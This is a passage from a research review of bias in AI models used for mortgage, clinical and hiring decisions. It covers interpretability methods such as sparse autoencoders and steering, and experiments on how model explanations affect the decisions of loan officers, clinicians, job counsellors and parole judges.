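A gap of 0.15 means the odds of "yes" were about 16% higher for Black patients, and a gap of 0.51 means they were about 67% higher. All five gaps were statistically significant, so stating the patient's race affected the models' scores. Removing seven race-related features from the 2B model and nine from the 9B model hardly helped, and removing such features from five layers instead of one was no better.

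Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, the instruction over-corrected and pushed the model towards "yes" for White patients. In the realistic tasks, the instruction had a larger effect than removing features did, although instructions against bias had failed in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that one feature may carry much of the information about race in a simple task, while in a realistic task that information may be spread across features and mixed with medical concepts. They may also have removed the wrong features. They chose features whose descriptions concerned race, ethnicity or nationality, but a feature can respond to a patient's race without influencing the answer. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) selects features by response and by influence separately. Ahsan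 and Wallace estimated that each race feature had only a small influence on the answers, so better descriptions alone would not have solved the problem.

### Why only one search found race

Tripathy and Buckmann also applied sparse autoencoders, to four layers of Gemma 3 12B. They looked for features that differed between applications with Black and White names, after adjusting for financial details and county. None of the features they found had a meaning related to race. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. Autoencoder size alone is a weak explanation, since Ahsan and Wallace found their race feature with autoencoders of the same size, though in smaller models.

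The texts probably matter more. A mortgage application contained only one clue to race, the name, while a hospital note could mention race directly and describe illnesses, drug use and time in prison. Ahsan and Wallace also took each feature's highest value anywhere in the note, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann's main comparisons used the last token, where the name changed the activations by only about 1%. A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so it could easily lose such a small difference. Looking for features at the name itself would test this explanation.

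Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation of 113 classification tasks in which autoencoder features were no better than the original activations at detecting a known concept. In another, prompting a model steered it better than strengthening a feature did. One reason is that the features contain less information than the activations they represent. This matters less for discovery, because once researchers have named a concept, they can check for it directly in the texts.

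The clinical study fits this argument well. The autoencoder revealed an association with incarceration that the researchers had not specified, but it was a poor tool for reducing bias. The next step would be to test whether the model's medical judgements change when a mention of prison is added to otherwise identical notes. The argument explains less well why the two studies differ, since both started from a known concept, race, and searched for features that matched it.

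Other results suggest caution about using autoencoders to measure or remove bias. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used several sets of autoencoders to remove features related to stereotypes. One set reduced bias far more than the others, and two had almost no effect. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) examined software that grades spoken language. An autoencoder made speakers' characteristics easier to separate but weakened the signal of bias in the scores, and the original activations were at least as good for measuring bias. A failed search with one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable information about race.

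### What a signal can do and what it does

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that testing a model's outputs is not enough, because a model with fair outputs can still have internal biases that affect its decisions under other conditions. Their steering results show that pushing the model's internal representations far enough in the direction of the racial difference can change decisions, but not that this difference changes decisions in normal use.

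Suppose a model denies a loan whenever an internal number exceeds 30. The number is 10 for an applicant with a White name and 11 for the same applicant with a Black name. Adding 40 times the difference to the White applicant's number raises it to 50, and the model denies the loan. In normal use, both numbers are well below 30, so the name does not change the decision.

In the same study's paired test, changing the name produced every internal difference at its normal size. This changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs, in almost equal numbers each way. For these applications and this prompt, the evidence is against any sizeable effect of race on approvals.

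Strong steering can also put a network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even mixing natural values can do this. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of the point (1, 0) with the vertical position of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Such a state is harmless if the difference does not affect the rest of the network. But it can also activate pathways that the model does not normally use, and these may produce the result the researchers expected.

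To study such cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added artificial pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but some interventions activated them and produced the expected answer through them. In a pronoun task, two common measures of how far the changed activations were from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying these cases. An investigator therefore can't rely on those measures to tell whether steering worked through the model's normal mechanism.

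In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons being outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% did in a grammar task, but only with an intervention designed to avoid the directions the model normally uses. The problem may therefore be uncommon, though they did not test race or pushes of 40 times the natural difference. Their detection method, which holds the neurons in later layers within the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, could be applied to the mortgage model. If the steered denials turned back into approvals, steering must have relied on abnormal activity.

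*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such effects an illusion, because changing one part of the activations can produce an effect that another part normally cancels. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that label. In practice, a lender needs to know whether the effect occurs with real applications.

To check how much of an intervention's effect comes from the intervention itself, researchers can compare it with copying activations from one version of an application into the other, without enlarging them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends this comparison. When Qwen2.5 0.5B read film reviews, changing a single trained direction moved its answer three times as far as copying all the activations at the same point. The extra effect came from how the researchers had trained the direction. They did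 not test steering and caution that their numbers do not carry over to it, but the same comparison would be useful for the mortgage model.

If the two names have the same number of tokens, copying a whole layer from the Black version into the White version has exactly the same effect as changing the name. Researchers could then copy only the part of the activations that lies along the racial direction, and separately copy the rest. For small changes, the two effects add up to roughly the effect of changing the name, which is close to zero on average for these mortgages. If the racial part lowered the approval score by 0.4 points and the rest raised it by 0.4, the model would be using information about race and offsetting it, as Tripathy and Buckmann suspect. If neither part had much effect, the model would contain the information but not use it.

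Researchers can also remove the natural difference and see whether a gap closes, as Karvonen and Marks did with résumés. The mortgage decisions had no gap, but adding realistic details to the prompt might produce one, as it did in hiring. In the clinical study, stating race produced gaps, but removing the race features barely changed the gaps, so those features were not the main cause.

**Checking against real inputs.** In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) limited their steering to the range of signals that the models produced on a set of ordinary sentences. They tested credit decisions on 1,000 applicant profiles, then checked the results by adding men's and women's names to the profiles. The table shows how much more often the models predicted bad credit for women than for men, in percentage points, as of January 2026. The steering column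 is an estimate from gradually changing the strength of the gender signal.

| Model | Gender stated | Steering | Most strongly gendered names | Wider range of names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −0.5 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

Llama showed almost no gender gap when the applicant's gender was stated, but steering suggested a substantial gap in favour of women, and strongly gendered names produced a gap of similar size. The result with names is much better evidence of a real risk than steering alone, because an applicant could have one of those names. With a wider range of names, the gap was only half a point, so the steering result overstates the effect for most applicants.

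The same study's results for race show why the check is necessary. In all four models, steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers raised conviction rates in an invented court case by about 2 to 20 percentage points, but stating that the defendant was Black lowered them by 6 to 15 points. An auditor who relied on steering alone would have wrongly predicted that stating the defendant was Black would raise conviction rates.

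## What people do with the explanations they are shown

An auditor can spend weeks studying a model's attributions or activations, but a loan officer or doctor usually has to decide after seeing one case, one prediction and perhaps one chart of reasons. Regulators hope the reasons will help such people catch a model's mistakes. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI explainable so that clinicians can review it.

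An explanation can change how fair people think a model is, whether they notice a real bias in it, and how equally they treat the groups in their final decisions. One of these can change without the others. A loan officer who sees that a model deducted 10 points because the applicant is a woman may call the model unfair and still refuse her the loan because her total score is low.

### A biased loan model, with and without reasons

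Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people recruited online to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, and kept the responses of 350. Each person judged ten applications, read some information about the model, then judged ten more. All participants saw the model's prediction for every application, and 206 also saw a bar chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment.

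The researchers used data on real loans but assigned the applicants fictional genders, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. One model had gender as an input. Another had the applicant's college instead, which was a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. In each set of ten applications, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men.

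The table shows the effect of adding the chart in the first set, before participants had read anything about bias.

| Outcome | Model using gender | Model using college |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement that the AI was fair, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Participants who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
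| Women whom participants expected to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men whom participants expected to repay on time | −4 points (not significant) | No change |
| Women's rate divided by men's rate | −0.13 | −0.10 |

The chart helped people notice the bias when it showed gender, but not when the bias operated through college. In both cases it made their predictions less equal. With five women in each set, a 13-point drop means about two more unfavourable predictions for every three participants.

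Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Some people who didn't see the chart judged a college by whether they had heard of it, while some who saw the chart adopted the model's assessment. One of them wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The chart did help some people resist the bias. Those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to give a favourable or neutral prediction.

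Every model in the experiment was biased, so the lower fairness ratings may show that people detected the bias or only that they distrust any chart that includes gender. An experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, which Goyal and colleagues cite, makes the second reading plausible. In that experiment, explanations that highlighted protected attributes lowered perceived fairness, and people overruled the AI more when they perceived it as less fair, even where overruling it made the results less fair.

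**Telling people about the bias.** Before the second set, the researchers told all participants that the model's rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below the 80% threshold in US anti-discrimination guidelines. Some of those whose model used college also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The table shows how much the ratio of women's rate to men's then rose in participants' own predictions.

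| What participants learned | With the chart | Without the chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model using gender: the bias | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Model using college: the bias | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Model using college: the bias and the link to gender | +0.16 | +0.06 |

Only the +0.10 and +0.16 were statistically significant. Goyal and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor disclosures are enough by themselves. But the evidence that disclosure needs a chart to work is thin because the groups without the chart were smaller (45 to 51 people, against 68 or 69) and the differences between the columns could be due to chance. The study also had no group that judged a second set without any disclosure, so practice may explain part of the change.

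People who saw both the chart and the disclosures made predictions that were roughly as equal as those of people who saw neither, with ratios differing by at most 0.03. Disclosure therefore seems to have undone the harm from the chart but achieved little more. Some participants were unmoved by it, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

That participant's view was reasonable in this experiment. The researchers had made women less likely to repay, so following the biased model raised expected accuracy by 4 points with gender and 2 with college. The experiment measures whether people make their predictions more equal, not whether they correct a model's mistakes.

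Explanations may also keep affecting people's decisions after they are no longer shown. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin on bidding for rental housing. Explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, and their decisions remained less fair after they could no longer see the model's predictions or the explanations.

### Heatmaps that highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray

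Doctors know more about their subject than online participants know about lending, so they might be better at spotting a model that uses irrelevant information. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

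Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density.

Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

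| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial found no clear benefit but does not rule out that heatmaps recover more than half of the loss. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have.

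Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. Bones are clearly the wrong place to look for pneumonia, but to recognise the bias itself, a clinician would have had to work out from three patients at most that low bone density was a clue to age and that the model was using age.

Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the paper's conclusion that heatmaps "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". But the study mainly measured diagnostic accuracy, which cannot distinguish clinicians who missed the bias from those who noticed it and followed the model anyway, as many of Goyal's participants seem to have done. Overall accuracy also does not show how much the gap between older and younger patients widened.

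Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a similar weakness with an inaccurate model. They showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, then the model's heatmaps and diagnoses. The model was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved participants' accuracy, but not when the model was wrong or when students looked at images showing an injury or disease.

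### Job counsellors and college graduates

A public employment service in the European Union has to assess each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave the service's counsellors a model that rated this risk as low, medium or high. The counsellors used it in their daily work, with real consequences for the people they advised. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 77 counsellors at three job centres saw only the model's rating and score, while 79 at three other centres also saw an explanation, which listed the six inputs with the largest Shapley values. All of them could replace the model's rating with their own.

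The researchers looked for an input that the counsellors and the model interpreted differently. Using data from the centres without explanations, they fitted one formula to the model's ratings and another to the counsellors' changes to those ratings. The formulas showed that the model tended to rate college graduates as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

Wan and colleagues then examined 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high risk, and checked in December 2021 who had stayed unemployed. Counsellors' final assessments were correct less often at the centres with explanations than at the other centres for people for whom the same inputs would have appeared. The gap was 13.9 percentage points when college education was among the six inputs and 3.5 points when it was not.

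Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors changed the model's rating. Without explanations, the ratings they changed were less accurate than those they left alone, by 16 points for people whose college education would have appeared in the explanation and by 43 points for other people. Counsellors therefore seem to have been relatively good at choosing which ratings to change in the first group. With explanations, the gap for that group grew to 28 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that seeing college education on the list drew counsellors' attention to their disagreement with the model and away from other relevant facts about the person.

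When college education appeared, counsellors' confidence rose by 0.17 points on a five-point scale for ratings they kept and fell by 0.16 points for ratings they changed.

The main weakness is that the researchers randomised six job centres, not individual counsellors, so a difference in graduates' job prospects between the towns with and without explanations could have produced the same result. The pandemic also began halfway through the experiment, and counsellors' optimism about graduates might have been more accurate in an ordinary year. Although the model used age, the analysis did not compare groups of people, so it cannot show whether explanations widened or narrowed a gap between older and younger jobseekers.

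### Noticing something and interpreting it

The counsellors had each person's education on file, so the dispute about graduates was not about a missing fact. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on two reasons why an expert and an AI system may disagree. The AI may have detected something the expert overlooked (an attention difference), or the two may interpret the same information differently (a comprehension difference). An expert can accept that she overlooked a fact without doubting her own judgement, but to give way on an interpretation, she has to believe that the AI's judgement is better than hers.

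Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is healthy, but an AI system classifies the patient as ill. In half of such cases, the AI has detected a spot on the scan that she missed, and 80% of these patients are ill. In the other half, she has seen the spot too but considers it harmless, and 40% of the patients are ill. She changes her diagnosis whenever illness is more likely than not.

If the AI gives its reasons, a doctor follows its recommendation only when it has found a spot that she missed. If it gives only a recommendation, she cannot tell whether it found one. The average chance of illness across both kinds of case is 60%, so she follows the recommendation every time. Hiding the reasons makes the AI more persuasive, because the cases where it found a spot make its recommendation credible in the cases where it didn't.

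Hiding the reasons has also made her less accurate. With reasons, she judges correctly for 80% of the patients whose spot she missed and 60% of the others, or 70% overall. Without reasons, she judges correctly for 60% overall. Li and colleagues argue that hiding reasons can still improve accuracy when people worry about their reputations. Skilled experts sometimes have good grounds for overruling an AI, and less skilled ones may copy them to look skilled, even when the AI is right. If hiding the reasons leads skilled experts to follow the AI more often, following it no longer looks like a lack of skill.

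The job-centre results fit this theory loosely. Displaying college education turned a possible attention difference into an obvious comprehension difference, and decisions worsened most where counsellors overruled the model. But the theory predicts how often counsellors overrule the model, while the regressions measure only accuracy and confidence.

Goyal's results seem to show the opposite, because people agreed with the model more when the chart exposed a difference in interpretation. The theory allows for this if people have little confidence in their own judgement. One participant wrote that an AI is "usually better than a professional let alone an amateur like me". Repeating the experiment with experienced loan officers would show whether a firm view about gender and repayment protects people from a biased explanation.

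The theory may also help explain the clinicians' results. Li and colleagues point out that an AI system that marks abnormalities on an image is still uninterpretable if the doctor doesn't know how much importance it gives them. A clinician looking at a highlighted bone could have assumed the model had detected something she couldn't see.

### Results that seem to favour explanations

Some studies report that explanations help, including *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but the AI's advice in that study was always correct. An explanation that makes people follow correct advice more often will raise their accuracy, even if it would make them follow wrong advice just as readily. The study therefore cannot show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

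Other studies found that the AI's advice had a clear effect and the explanation added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. Seeing an AI suggestion shifted their prescriptions significantly, but also seeing the importance of each input did not shift them further. How useful the doctors said they found the explanations was unrelated to whether the explanations had influenced them.

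A more promising result in the same review comes from a study of 118 non-experts. Those who saw altered images showing what would have changed the AI's prediction reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw heatmap-style explanations. Such images might reveal a bias that a heatmap does not identify. But these are self-reports, and the intensive-care doctors' ratings poorly predicted what they did. More trust is also harmful when the model is biased.

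**Charts of a model's bias.** *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, November 2026) reports direct evidence that explanations narrow gaps between groups. In the study, 48 people granted or denied parole to invented candidates, half of them Black and half White. Participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of how racially biased the AI was. The researchers calculated the absolute difference between each participant's denial rates for Black and White candidates, then averaged it across participants.

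Ignoring the sign makes the average gap positive even for someone who tosses a coin for each candidate, because they will rarely deny parole to exactly equal numbers from both groups. With four candidates from each group, three denials in one group and one in the other make a gap of 50 percentage points. Such gaps shrink with more decisions. The table compares the reported gaps with the average gaps that fair coin tosses would produce.

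| Condition | Decisions | Reported racial gap, in points | Gap from coin tosses, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| AI recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

The number of decisions could account for the entire improvement. Daish and colleagues simulated their design beforehand and found this effect was not significant, which is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss figures. Giving participants the same number of decisions in every condition would have avoided the problem.

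They also report that the share of denials that were correct rose from 45% unaided to 63% with the chart, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45% is odd because half of the candidates had gone on to reoffend, so anyone who judged most candidates correctly would also be right in most of their denials. One possible cause is that participants who denied nobody were counted as 0% correct, and denying nobody is more likely with 8 decisions than with 32.

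Even without these problems, the experiment could not show that people correct a biased model, because the researchers balanced the recommendations to favour neither race and generated the charts from random numbers.

### Narrowing the gap in final decisions

The evidence for changing the form of the advice is better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of model only flagged a feature of the situation, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

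Flags worked here because people's own judgement was fairer than the model's. But Amsterdam's caseworkers, working without a model, wrongly flagged women more often than men, so handing decisions back to people like them would also bring back their bias. An organisation therefore has to measure the group gap in its staff's unaided decisions before it can expect them to correct the gap in a model's decisions.

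*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) makes this comparison for recruiters. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations scored 0.699 at most. After recruiters reviewed them, the score was 0.791, close to the 0.813 for candidates whom recruiters found by searching themselves. Goyal's participants also made more equal predictions than the model did in every condition, including those without a chart. People can therefore partly correct a biased model even when they don't see its reasons.

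To measure what an explanation adds, researchers would have to vary both the explanation and the group of the person being judged. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* varied only the patient's group. It randomly assigned 50 doctors to watch a video of the same patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman, and examined how they changed their decisions with AI assistance. If researchers also randomised whether the advice came with reasons, and made some of the advice biased, they could measure the gap in treatment between the groups with and without an explanation. Asking the doctors afterwards whether the AI had treated patients differently would show how many had noticed the bias but still followed the advice.
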